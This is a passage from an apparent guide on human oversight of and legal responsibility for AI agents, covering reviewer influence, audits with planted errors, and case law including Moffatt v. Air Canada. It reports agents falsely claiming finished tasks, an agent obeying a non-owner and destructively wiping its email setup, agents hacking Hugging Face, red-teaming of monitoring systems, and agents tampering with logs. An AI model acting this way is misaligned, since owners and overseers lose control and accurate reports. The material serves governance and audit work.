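The retailer would also have to change its process to use this measure. Its agent currently asks Chloe for approval only when it recommends paying a refund, so its recommendation never varies and explains none of the variation in her decisions. If the measure considered only the recommendation, her share would be 1 even if she refused just one request all year.

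### Why influence is different from blame

Chloe's click helped cause the $900 payment, even if her average share is close to zero. Neither fact is enough to determine whether she deserves blame.

A careful reviewer of a good agent will also have a low share. Suppose the agent is wrong about one claim in 100, equally often in each direction. A reviewer who corrects every mistake and changes nothing else reverses 1% of the recommendations, for a share of 0.08. Another reviewer, who reverses one recommendation in 100 at random, has the same share but leaves almost 2% of the final decisions wrong. A retailer that used the share as a performance target would encourage its reviewers to overrule the agent when it was right.

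In Douer and Meyer's model, the ideal reviewer's share of responsibility falls as the automation improves. In their example, the share is below 20% when the automation is more than twice as good as the person at telling the two kinds of case apart and both use the same priorities. They conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because a person can have an important role but almost no effect on outcomes. They also describe a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which someone has a duty but lacks the authority to carry it out. More authority would help in that case, but not when the person already has full authority and is worse than the automation at telling the cases apart.

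An average share also can't settle who was responsible for one past event. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures for that. One estimates how far the person's own information, rather than the system's, shaped their view of the situation. The other estimates how reasonable their action was, given everything they knew at the time, and equals 1 if they chose the best available option. If the customer's message and order history gave Chloe no cause for suspicion, she could score 1 on the second measure for approving the television refund, even though the claim was false.

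### How users and onlookers judge responsibility

People who judge an accident afterwards may not make these distinctions. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an Israeli dairy with 30 milk containers. When a sensor signals that a container is empty, an operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a container is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator acts on that signal, the detergent ruins the milk.

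Such a mistake costs 5,040 shekels on average. The operator can avoid it by walking to the container and looking inside, but if the alert was correct, the delay costs about 750 shekels. About one alert in 4,000 is false. The dairy gets nearly 3,900 alerts a month, so checking them all would cost about 2.9 million shekels a month and prevent about one such mistake. Even when the operator suspects that an alert is false, it is almost always correct. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert, and an operator who does so has a share of zero.

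The researchers described to five employees a case in which an operator acted on a false alert and the dairy lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. One of the five, a control-room operator, thought the operator in the case bore little responsibility. The other four, a shift supervisor, a quality manager, a finance chief and a production worker, held that operator fully responsible.

Some of the managers argued that the operator should have asked the shift supervisor, who had filled that container half an hour earlier. They have a point, because the calculation compares flushing only with a 15-minute walk. By the same figures, an operator who suspected a false alert should have called the supervisor if the call cost less than about 11 shekels. An operator who didn't suspect one had no reason to call. The study covered one person in each job at a single factory, so it can't show that managers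 in general judge operators too harshly.

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment comparing how users and onlookers judge the user's responsibility. Sixty engineering students worked in pairs. One member of each pair played a quality inspector, who judged from the height of a rectangle on a screen whether a factory item was defective, while the other sat behind and watched. The inspector made 100 decisions with help from an alert system that was right 87% of the time, and 100 with a weaker one that was right 69% of the time. The rectangles were hard enough to tell apart that an unaided person would do about as well as the weaker system.

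| | Accurate system | Weaker system |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's share if they used the system ideally | 12% | 69% |
| Inspector's actual share | 49% | 81% |
| Inspectors' rating of their own responsibility, from 1 to 7 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Onlookers' rating of the inspector's responsibility, from 1 to 7 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

The quality of the system affected onlookers' ratings of the inspectors' responsibility less than it affected the inspectors' own ratings. Onlookers' ratings differed by 1.1 points between the two systems, compared with 2.0 for the inspectors. Onlookers did not hold the inspectors more responsible overall, but they gave them somewhat more responsibility than the inspectors gave themselves when the system was good, and slightly less when it was poor.

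Douer and Meyer suggest, plausibly, that a manager, who sees less than these onlookers did, might be more biased, but they did not test this. They also asked how much the inspector had relied on the system and contributed to the decisions, not who deserved blame. All the participants were engineering students at one university, and 40% of the items were defective, whereas a much smaller share of the claims in Chloe's queue are false.

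The inspectors' own behaviour may matter more to a deployer. With the accurate system, they had about four times as much influence as they should have had, because they trusted it too little. The reported averages imply that they were right about 81% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports the same tendency in earlier experiments, among people whose own judgement was much worse than the system's. This tendency is the opposite of automation bias. A reviewer can make an agent's results worse by interfering too much as well as by approving everything.

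### What fits into 72 seconds

The students could take as long as they liked over each rectangle, and Douer and Meyer's model doesn't include time. Chloe's time is limited because she has 400 requests a day, which leaves 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks and 63 if she takes an hour of breaks.

In those seconds, she has to open the request, read the complaint, look at the order, decide and record the decision. Suppose a proper check, including a search of the warehouse's records, takes four minutes. Then 400 checks would take nearly 27 hours a day. Four people could do them if each worked seven hours a day, not counting breaks. The retailer would need three more reviewers, who would cost another $720 a day at $30 an hour for eight hours each.

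Alternatively, Chloe could check only some of the claims properly. If she spends 30 seconds on most requests and four minutes on the suspicious ones, she has time for 80 full checks a day without breaks:

(320 × 30) + (80 × 240) = 28,800 seconds, or eight hours

If four of the 400 claims are false, 80 full checks chosen at random would include fewer than one false claim on average. This arrangement therefore depends on whether a 30-second look reveals which claims need a full check. The false television claim looked ordinary without the warehouse's record, so Chloe would probably have given it only 30 seconds.

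The retailer can tell Chloe that she is responsible for investigating every claim, and she can agree, but however conscientious she is, she will still be about 19 hours short of the time she needs each day.

### What the remedies cost

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists what a person needs to control an action: authority to halt it, access to the relevant information, tools to change it, and time to intervene. Chloe had the authority to refuse the television refund, but not the time or information to see that she should. The remedies below supply different parts of what is missing.

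**Power to stop the agent.** Chloe can only refuse refunds one at a time. If she noticed 20 claims with the same forged courier receipt, she would need to pause that whole category of refund, including payments under $200 that never reach her. Honest customers would have to wait whenever she was wrong. The inspectors' results suggest that this could happen often if the agent is much better than she is at judging claims. The retailer could limit the delay by requiring Ben to extend or end her pause within an hour.

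A stop button, however, would have done little to prevent the $900 refund, because nothing on Chloe's screen gave her a reason to press it. It might even leave her worse off, since an investigator could say she had the power to prevent the loss. Staff in the loan officers' position would benefit more from the power to add missing facts and have a person reconsider the case, though this would take up the reviewer's time and could favour customers who argue well.

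**Fewer and better-chosen requests.** The retailer could raise the limit above which Chloe has to approve a refund. At $30 an hour, a four-minute check costs $2. If one claim in 100 is false and she catches every false one, checking saves an average of 1% of each claim's value, so it pays for itself on refunds above $200. If she catches only half, the break-even point rises to $400. A higher limit would give her more time for each remaining request, but the retailer would lose money on smaller false claims she might have caught, and dishonest customers may learn to stay under the limit.

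Choosing requests by risk would probably work better than choosing them by value alone. Software could compare each claim with the warehouse's records and send Chloe only those with no sign of a return. If that left the 120 requests a day that Ben originally expected, she could check each one properly, and a much larger proportion of them would be false. The retailer would have to pay for the link between the two systems, and honest customers would wait if the warehouse was slow to record their parcels. Nobody would look at a false claim that passed the comparison, for example because the customer had returned an empty box. Checking a small random sample of the claims that passed would help reveal such cases, but it would use some of the time saved.

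If the responsible person lacks control over the agent, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends moving responsibility to the role that has it. At the retailer, that means whoever sets the refund limit, decides what the approval screen displays and hires the reviewers. This could be Ben, if he has those powers, or someone above him. It could also be more than one person, though experts disagree about this. Whoever gave Chloe 400 requests a day would then have to answer for the errors she can't catch in 72 seconds per request, and would have a reason to change her workload.

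The drawbacks are that senior people's time is expensive and that they know less about individual claims. Chloe might also take less care if she thought the refunds were no longer her concern, much as the drone overseers with only one possible action felt less responsible for a crash. The retailer could leave her with a smaller duty that she can fulfil, such as comparing each claim with the warehouse's record and reporting any day she runs out of time.

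## How auditors test whether human responsibility is real

If the retailer gives Chloe that smaller duty, it still has to check whether she does it. An auditor, someone from outside the team, can do this by comparing the retailer's records with evidence of what people do. For AI agents, a sensible order is to check the register first, then the owners, the permissions and the logs, and finally whether anyone catches the agent's mistakes. The register comes first because testing how well Ben watches the refund agent is of little use if three unlisted agents also pay refunds.

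*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test the oversight that the EU AI Act requires. With a checklist, the auditor confirms that the overseer has had training, has heard of automation bias and has a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while the auditor measures whether they notice and correct faulty outputs. A checklist is cheap, but an organisation can satisfy every item while its overseers catch no faulty outputs. An empirical test needs people who know how to run such studies, and the results may not apply to another task or after a change of software or staff.

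The paper argues a position without new data, but the distinction is useful at every stage of an audit because the auditor can usually either read a document or run a test.

### A complete register

To find agents missing from the register, the auditor has to start from traces that agents leave elsewhere, such as payments, sign-in logs and bills from AI suppliers, and check whether each agent is registered. Suppose the retailer's register has 2,000 entries with every field filled in. If the auditor picks 60 payments made by software and can match only 54 to a registered agent, the register is still incomplete.

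IMDA recommends issuing all agent identities from one central system, so that an organisation can track its agents and remove those it no longer needs. A retailer could follow this advice and still miss an agent that an employee built at home and runs under their own login. To find it, the auditor could look for staff accounts whose activity looks automated, such as 90 order changes a minute or order changes throughout the night.

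Kurtz and Krawiecka report in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) that machine identities outnumber human ones in businesses by more than 80 to 1. That figure includes ordinary automated accounts and access tokens as well as agents, so an auditor has to sort through all of them to find the agents. It makes sense to start with the identities that can move money or delete data.

### Owners who know they are owners

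Software can compare every sponsor in the register with the retailer's current staff list, so the auditor doesn't need to sample. Entries without a person's name need more work. IMDA advises tying each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, so a deployer could follow the advice and still have entries that don't lead to a particular person.

The auditor has to talk to sponsors to find out whether they know about their role. Useful questions include what the agent does, how much it can spend, how the sponsor would stop it, and when they last looked at its work. If the auditor sends the questions in advance, a sponsor who had never heard of the agent can read its entry before the meeting.

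Written questionnaires are weaker still, because an agent may fill them in. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose work appears in IMDA's framework, built an agent that answers security and compliance questionnaires from a company's documents. At a large financial institution in Hong Kong, it cut the time for one task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Early in development, the agent gave inaccurate answers when it relied on expired documents, so the developers recorded each document's version and expiry date. Even when the documents are current, the answers come from what the company has written down and don't show what Ben knows.

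Interviewing 2,000 sponsors would take months, so the auditor needs a sample. Suppose they choose 60 agents at random and find that every one has a valid owner, meaning a current employee who can answer the questions. If 5% of the agents in the register lacked a valid owner, each choice would have a 95% chance of looking fine. The chance that all 60 looked fine would be:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, or 4.6%

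A clean sample would therefore be unlikely if 5% of agents had no valid owner, and even less likely if more did. To find the exact limit, the auditor looks for the share p at which a clean sample would occur 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

p ≈ 0.049, or 4.9%

The auditor can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of the agents in the register lack a valid owner. That could still be nearly 100 agents, although the true number might be zero. Larger samples give a lower limit.

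| Agents sampled, all with valid owners | Highest share that could lack one (95% confidence) | Agents in a register of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 190 |
| 60 | 4.9% | About 100 |
| 150 | 2.0% | About 40 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 20 |

If one of the 60 agents had no valid owner, the limit would rise from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

These calculations are valid only if the auditor chooses the agents at random. If Ben's department picks the 60 agents for inspection, it will probably pick the ones it knows best. Sponsors who don't reply also have to count as failures until the auditor reaches them, because replacing them with more responsive colleagues would remove the cases the audit is meant to find.

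A random sample also gives an agent that books meeting rooms the same weight as one that pays refunds. If 80 of the 2,000 agents can spend money, the auditor should interview the sponsors of all 80 and sample the rest.

### Permissions that match the signature

Ben signed for version 1.4 of the refund agent, which could pay up to $200 without approval. To check that the running agent still matches what he signed for, the auditor needs the live settings, taken directly from the payments system. Suppose Ana raised the limit to $300 for a sale in October and forgot to lower it. Ben's acknowledgment and the delegation record would still match, so an auditor who compared only those two documents would find nothing wrong.

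Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that organisations set agents' access at deployment and then cannot verify that it remains appropriate. Permissions can also build up through small approvals. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's examples, keeps permission to edit files for one session by default, but can keep permission to run a command permanently for a project. It can ask again if a permitted command looks suspicious, but after a year an engineer may still have granted dozens of standing permissions that no manager has seen.

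If Ben had signed for an agent with a scope as vague as "handles customer refunds", almost any permission would fit it, and the auditor could report only that the document set no real limit.

Even when the settings look right, the auditor should try to break the limits in a test copy of the system. They could have the agent attempt a $201 refund without approval. They could then have it attempt five refunds on the same order, because a list of permissions is unlikely to reveal a missing limit on the total.

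Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, avoids a mismatch between the signed scope and the agent's permissions by using one digital credential for both. Its human resources director issues the credential before each monthly payroll, stating which employees' records the agent can use and the most it can transfer. Hardware blocks anything outside those limits and records the attempt. An auditor can therefore spend less time comparing documents and more time asking how the director chose the limit, since a director who approves a generous limit every month without looking at it would still pass the technical check.

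### From a payment to a person

To test the logs, the auditor should choose payments from the retailer's bank statement and ask someone who has never worked with the agents to trace each one to a person. If the retailer chooses the payments, it can prepare a perfect trail in advance. Starting from the bank statement also reveals payments missing from the logs. If the bank paid 9,000 refunds in November and the agents' log contains 8,988, the auditor should ask why the other 12 weren't logged.

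An audit trail can name the wrong person. If AI agents use an employee's login, the log attributes every payment they make to her. Comparing the log with the staff rota would expose this if the log showed her approving 30 refunds while she was on holiday. The auditor can also show her a few recent approvals and ask whether she recognises them, though she may misremember.

The auditor also needs to know who can change the log. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that monitoring records help against a hostile agent only if the agent cannot interfere with them. The refund agent may not be hostile, but letting it edit or delete its own log would be a needless risk. The auditor can use the agent's account to try to delete an entry from a copy of the log, since a written policy that logs are "tamper-proof" is not enough.

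### Approval rates and response times

Auditors test whether human responsibility is real mostly by checking records. For regular audits of human approvals, IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals, how long they take, and whose decisions differ sharply from those of other reviewers. Few rejections may mean that reviewers are approving everything, and quick responses may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue.

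These measures cost little because the retailer already collects most of the data, but they are weak evidence on their own. If four of Chloe's 400 daily requests are false, a perfect reviewer and one who refuses four at random both approve 99% of requests, but the second would catch a false claim only about once every 25 working days. A month with no refusals would justify a closer look, although the agent might simply have improved.

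Auditors can use response times to rule out careful review more reliably than to confirm it. Nobody can read a 300-word complaint in three seconds, so a three-second approval is good evidence that the reviewer didn't read it. But a reviewer who takes two minutes may have spent most of that time on something else.

Auditors can't find careless reviewers by comparing them with their peers if most reviewers approve everything, because the careful reviewer will be the outlier. Reviewers who know what the auditor measures can also appear careful by waiting a minute before clicking and refusing a few claims each day.

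Auditors can't reliably detect over-reliance by asking reviewers how careful they are. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) adopts a definition of over-reliance as behavior, not a feeling or an attitude. A reviewer might say she distrusts the agent, or sign a statement that she checks every claim, and still approve whatever it proposes when she is busy.

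### Planting errors

An auditor can test this more directly by planting false claims in Chloe's queue, with the payments blocked, and counting how many she refuses. The auditor should write the claims and have someone outside Chloe's team add them.

Suppose the auditor plants 60 false claims and Chloe refuses 45, or 75%. Her long-term rate could be higher or lower, because another 60 claims might have given a different result. Statisticians often use the Wilson interval to estimate the range:

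(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.75, n = 60 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 63% to 84%. If the retailer had decided beforehand that reviewers must catch at least 80%, this test could not establish whether Chloe meets the standard. Narrowing the interval to about 5 percentage points either side would take nearly 290 planted claims.

The overall rate can also be high despite a serious weakness. Suppose 40 of the planted claims gave the wrong order number, which Chloe can see on her screen, and the other 20 falsely stated that the goods had come back. She might catch all 40 wrong order numbers but only five of the 20 false claims about returns. Her total would still be 45 out of 60, but her rate for the kind of claim that cost the retailer $900 would be 25%, with an interval from about 11% to 47%.

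The difference also points to missing information as a cause. Chloe has the information to recognise only one of the two kinds of false claim, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) includes access to information among the conditions for effective oversight.

The auditor should also add valid claims that look odd, because someone who refused everything would catch every planted error. If Chloe refuses six of 60 of these claims, the retailer is probably turning away some honest customers. She would refuse a smaller share of ordinary claims, so the auditor shouldn't apply that 10% rate to the whole queue.

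Planting claims too quickly can spoil the result. Chloe normally gets about four false claims a day. Adding all 60 over ten working days would more than double that number, and she might become more alert than usual. Spreading them over 60 working days adds only one a day, but the auditor has to wait about 12 weeks. The planted claims also need to resemble real ones. If they all come from customer accounts created that morning, Chloe may learn to spot them by the age of the account rather than by signs of fraud.

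Writing 60 false claims at half an hour each would take 30 hours, or $900 at $30 an hour. The cost that Langer and colleagues worry about therefore looks manageable for refunds, but it would be much higher for a recruitment agent. A claim about a television is true or false, but people can disagree about which applicant is best, and Langer and colleagues note that different definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. The auditor could still plant clear errors, such as a missing qualification, but a recruiter who catches those may still miss unfair treatment.

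Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. But this may miss cases where the checklist result is clear but wrong. For example, Chloe would pass because she has had training, knows about automation bias and can refuse any request. It would be safer to require tests with planted errors whenever an agent's mistakes could do serious harm, regardless of the checklist result.

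### Testing Ben's checks and the stop button

Most refunds never reach Chloe, so the auditor also has to test whether Ben is doing his part. His acknowledgment commits him to checking 40 unapproved refunds every Monday, so by 30 November he should have checked 520 refunds over 13 Mondays. Thirteen completed forms would satisfy a checklist.

The auditor can learn more from what he found. If 1% of small refunds went to dishonest customers and Ben chose his samples at random, he should have seen about five. The chance that 520 refunds included none would be:

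0.99⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

If the reviewer who samples refunds reports no false claims, either false claims are much rarer than 1% or he is missing them. Planting a few among the refunds he samples would help the auditor tell which. The creation dates of the 13 forms are also worth checking, in case the reviewer filled them all in the night before the audit.

Finally, Ben should stop the agent while the auditor watches. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists confirming that a person can take control at any time as one way to verify oversight. A stop button on a screen is not enough, because Ben may not have permission to use it, or payments may continue for several minutes on tokens the agent already has. The auditor should record when Ben gives the order and when the last payment leaves. Running the test at a quiet hour would limit the inconvenience to customers.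 The retailer should also test whether Ben's deputy, Priya, can stop the agent when he is away.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI. The contents list published by Standards Australia includes clauses on internal audit, on documented information, and on roles, responsibilities and authorities.

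According to the audit firm Schellman, an organisation must assign roles and responsibilities in writing. It must also produce a Statement of Applicability that justifies including or excluding each control in one of the standard's annexes. Schellman describes this statement as the auditor's main starting point.

An internal audit under the standard checks whether the management system conforms to the standard and to the organisation's own policies, and whether the organisation has put it into effect. *ISO 42001 for Internal Auditors* explains that the audit does not test whether a particular AI model reaches a performance benchmark. The retailer could therefore conform even if its refund agent often made mistakes, as long as it had assessed and managed that risk as the standard requires.

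The rule about the organisation's own policies is most useful to an auditor when those policies are specific. If the retailer's policy states that a person compares every refund above $200 with the warehouse's records, the auditor can ask for proof. A policy that mentions only "appropriate human oversight" gives the auditor much less to test, so a cautious company has a reason to keep its policies vague. Langer and colleagues raise a similar problem with the law, warning that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and that organisations can defend whatever they did as the best possible option. Ben's acknowledgment makes that defence harder because he wrote down his limits before the launch.

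A certificate also does not settle whether an organisation complies with the law. The standards company BSI tells customers that the standard does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* uses one of the standard's controls to check that an organisation has defined and documented its oversight, but lists separate checks for whether people can supervise the system and take control of it. Customers should also ask which systems a certificate covers, because the organisation defines the scope and may have left out the refund agent.

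### Who audits and who pays

An internal auditor can get access quickly and repeat the tests every few months, but works for the company being audited. The retailer can reduce this conflict of interest by having the auditor report to the board instead of to Ben's manager, who wanted the agent launched.

An outside auditor has no career to protect at the retailer but may want its business again next year. If the people being audited choose the auditor and approve the fee, an auditor who reports awkward findings risks losing that business. The board could instead choose the auditor and fix the fee before the work begins, much as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of outside reviewers for the company's risk reports. The auditor should also choose the samples, because an auditor who sees only what the retailer selects has little independence.

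Outside auditors need enough access to check what they are told. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) had access to OpenAI's internal code, documents and staff for three weeks. This let them examine how much of its agents' work the company monitored and find new weaknesses in the monitoring system. METR (2026), the research organisation where Rein works, had also described a three-week exercise at Anthropic that found several vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had fixed by the time METR published its account. Both exercises tested monitoring systems at AI developers, not whether a shop's named owner for an agent does the job, but a deployer could give its auditor similar access.

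The client may also control what the auditor can publish. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, followed six days of work at OpenAI. It opens with a statement that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Readers have to take the investigators' word for this, but that is much better than having to guess. Auditors of agent deployments could likewise state what they asked for and didn't get.

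### When people expect an audit

Expecting an audit might make people more careful, but the experiments on accountability had mixed results. None of them tested people who oversaw AI agents for months while expecting an audit.

An audit announced in advance will probably improve the paperwork most, because Ben can complete his missing forms and sponsors can read about their agents the week before. Unannounced tests spread through the year give people a reason to be careful every day, because any claim might be a test.

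If Chloe expects a warning for every planted claim she misses, she has a reason to refuse doubtful but valid claims, and colleagues who spot a test have a reason to tip one another off. The retailer could instead agree to use the first round of results to fix the process. If Chloe catches five of 20 false returns, it could add the warehouse's records to her screen, reduce her workload and plant another 20. If she then catches 18, she never needed a warning. If she still catches only five, even though the records show which claims are false and she has time to read them, her manager has a better reason to talk to her about how she works.

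## How responsibility is settled after an agent causes harm

After a loss, the retailer has to establish which agent acted, what it did and who gave it the authority. It needs those facts before it can fairly decide whether to discipline anyone, who should pay and what to repair. People under pressure tend to make these decisions first. A customer wants the money today, and a manager may have blamed Chloe before anyone has opened the logs.

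### Which agent acted, and what it did

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law cannot hold anyone accountable for harm caused by an AI until that AI is identified. "Thin" identification connects an action to a human in charge of the AI. "Thick" identification distinguishes each agent as a separate actor with lasting goals of its own, which would let the law penalise the agent directly, for example by taking its funds.

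Both tasks are difficult because agents can copy themselves, pass work to agents built on other companies' models, and then disappear. In a hypothetical example, a homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet. The assistant launches 17 copies of itself and consults several other agents. When the FBI asks three months later why the house has been using a defence contractor's network, some of the agents no longer exist.

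Thin identification is enough for the $900 refund because the payment token names both agents and the delegation record leads to Ben. Arbel and colleagues also want thick identification, and propose a new kind of company that humans would own and AIs would run, with a digital certificate on every action. That would make actions easier to trace, but a harmed customer would still depend on the company having enough money to pay, and its owners might be liable only if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

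An agent's own account is a poor guide for investigators trying to establish what it did. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which 20 AI researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

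One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, had no authority over Ash but got it to agree to keep a fictional password secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for that. She kept pressing until it offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then wiped its local email setup and announced that the reset was complete. Chris had to reinstall the setup by hand and found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

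An investigator who read only Ash's messages would have concluded that the secret was gone. Human accounts can also change from one telling to the next. The detailed report of the incident describes the loss of a local email setup, but the paper's later discussion of responsibility describes Ash deleting "the owner's entire mail server", which would be a very different loss to compensate.

### Five parties who could be at fault

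Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with Natalie, Ash, Chris, the developers of the agent's software framework, or the company that trained the underlying model. They do not answer the question, but their description of the incident supports a partial answer.

Natalie asked for the deletion and confirmed it, knowing the account was not hers. The project had invited her to break things, so she hardly deserves blame, but a stranger who did the same to a working business would deserve it. Chris could have restricted whose instructions Ash followed. The model's developer trained a model that gave in to repeated requests, but had no control over this email account. Ash helped cause the loss but has no means of compensating anyone for it.

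The framework's developers seem less responsible than a question from Shapira and colleagues implies. The question refers to "the framework developers who gave the agent unrestricted shell access", meaning the freedom to run any command, but the researchers' description of the set-up lists that access among the project's choices. If that description is right, much of the developers' supposed share of responsibility belongs to the people who deployed the agent.

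Ash asked the wrong person to confirm the deletion. A log that recorded only "user confirmed" would make the deletion look properly authorised. The retailer's log therefore needs to show who approved an action and whether that person had the authority to approve it.

The researchers set out to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do, and they tested models from early 2026. Their colleagues could also settle the matter among themselves. An outsider who loses money can more simply make the organisation pay and leave it to work out the shares internally.

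### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how such a claim can work. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, as explained on another page of the website that the chatbot linked to in its answer. Moffatt applied within a week of booking the first flight, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference between the fare paid and the reduced fare.

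The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had made the statement negligently, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance had caused a loss. The tribunal found that Moffatt had proved all five.

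Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was just part of the website. The correct policy was elsewhere on the site, but Rivers found that this made no difference because customers had no reason to trust one page more than another.

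That reasoning could cause problems for a deployer that follows IMDA's advice to make customers responsible for double-checking what an agent tells them. A prominent warning might make a customer's reliance less reasonable, but the tribunal did not have to consider such a warning.

Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of 812.02 Canadian dollars. Its poor records contributed to the result. It relied on contract terms without supplying them, so that defence failed. It also denied Moffatt's figure for the reduced fare without offering another, and the tribunal inferred that any evidence the airline had would not have helped its case. The airline gave no information about the nature of the chatbot. A record of who had compared the chatbot's answers with the fares policy would at least have given the airline some evidence on reasonable care.

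The tribunal's decision does not discuss which employee was responsible for the chatbot. If a manager had signed a form accepting "full responsibility" for it, Moffatt's claim against the airline would have been the same.

As Business Law Today points out, this was not a court decision. It also concerned wrong information, whereas an agent can move money or delete files. But a company would probably find it harder to deny responsibility for an agent's actions than for wrong information, because it must have given the agent the power to act.

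### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has since adopted a similar principle in a bill that became law in October 2025, according to CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Because it includes the word "used", the section covers a retailer that bought its agent as well as the company that built it.

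The section also preserves every other defence. The table shows how the section applies to a hypothetical lawsuit in which a customer complains that the refund agent wrongly charged their card.

| The retailer's argument | Does the section allow it? |
|---|---|
| "The agent did this by itself." | No |
| "The bank charged the card, and the agent had nothing to do with it." | Yes, as evidence about causation |
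| "Nobody could reasonably have foreseen this kind of mistake." | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| "The supplier changed the model without telling us." | Yes, as evidence of someone else's share of the fault |

The first and third arguments may be hard to distinguish. A retailer barred from arguing that the agent acted by itself may argue instead that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Courts will have to decide in each case whether that is evidence about foreseeability or the forbidden defence reworded.

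The bill's supporters argued in a letter to the governor (University of San Diego, 2025) that injured people would otherwise have no recourse, since an AI has no bank account or liability insurance. They compared a company that blames its AI to a negligent owner who blames a dangerous dog. The technology group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, fearing that it would exclude relevant evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. The final text expressly allows evidence on all three.

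With those protections, the law changes less than its title suggests. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant winning with the argument the bill would forbid, and noted that claimants would still have to prove every element of their case. Its only example of a defendant trying the argument was *Moffatt*, for which it relied on a BBC article that attributed the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline rather than to the tribunal. The law's main value may be that deployers know in advance that they cannot use this argument.

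No published ruling appears to have applied the section, but two lawsuits filed in California in November 2026 suggest how the argument will develop. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business over incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database.

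California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, accusing the company of making deceptive safety claims and being a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI was testing models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. OpenAI can contest these allegations, but they show that when a defendant cannot blame the AI, much of the dispute will concern what people knew beforehand.

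Federal law may go further. In autumn 2026, several US senators from both parties pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### What a signed acknowledgment can prove

Suppose the refund agent had told an honest customer to keep a faulty television and promised a $900 refund, and the retailer then refused to pay. The customer could bring much the same claim as Moffatt. Ben's acknowledgment would not protect the retailer, because a promise between Ben and his employer cannot remove the rights of a customer who never agreed to it. The acknowledgment would not normally make Ben owe the refund either.

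The document could still be important evidence of what the retailer knew. If one of the gaps Ben listed, such as the missing warehouse records, later harmed an outsider, the outsider's lawyer could use the list to show that the harm was foreseeable. The retailer could use the same document to show that it had tested the agent, set limits and planned weekly checks. The law firm Baker Botts expects records from deployment to serve as evidence when someone challenges the deployment.

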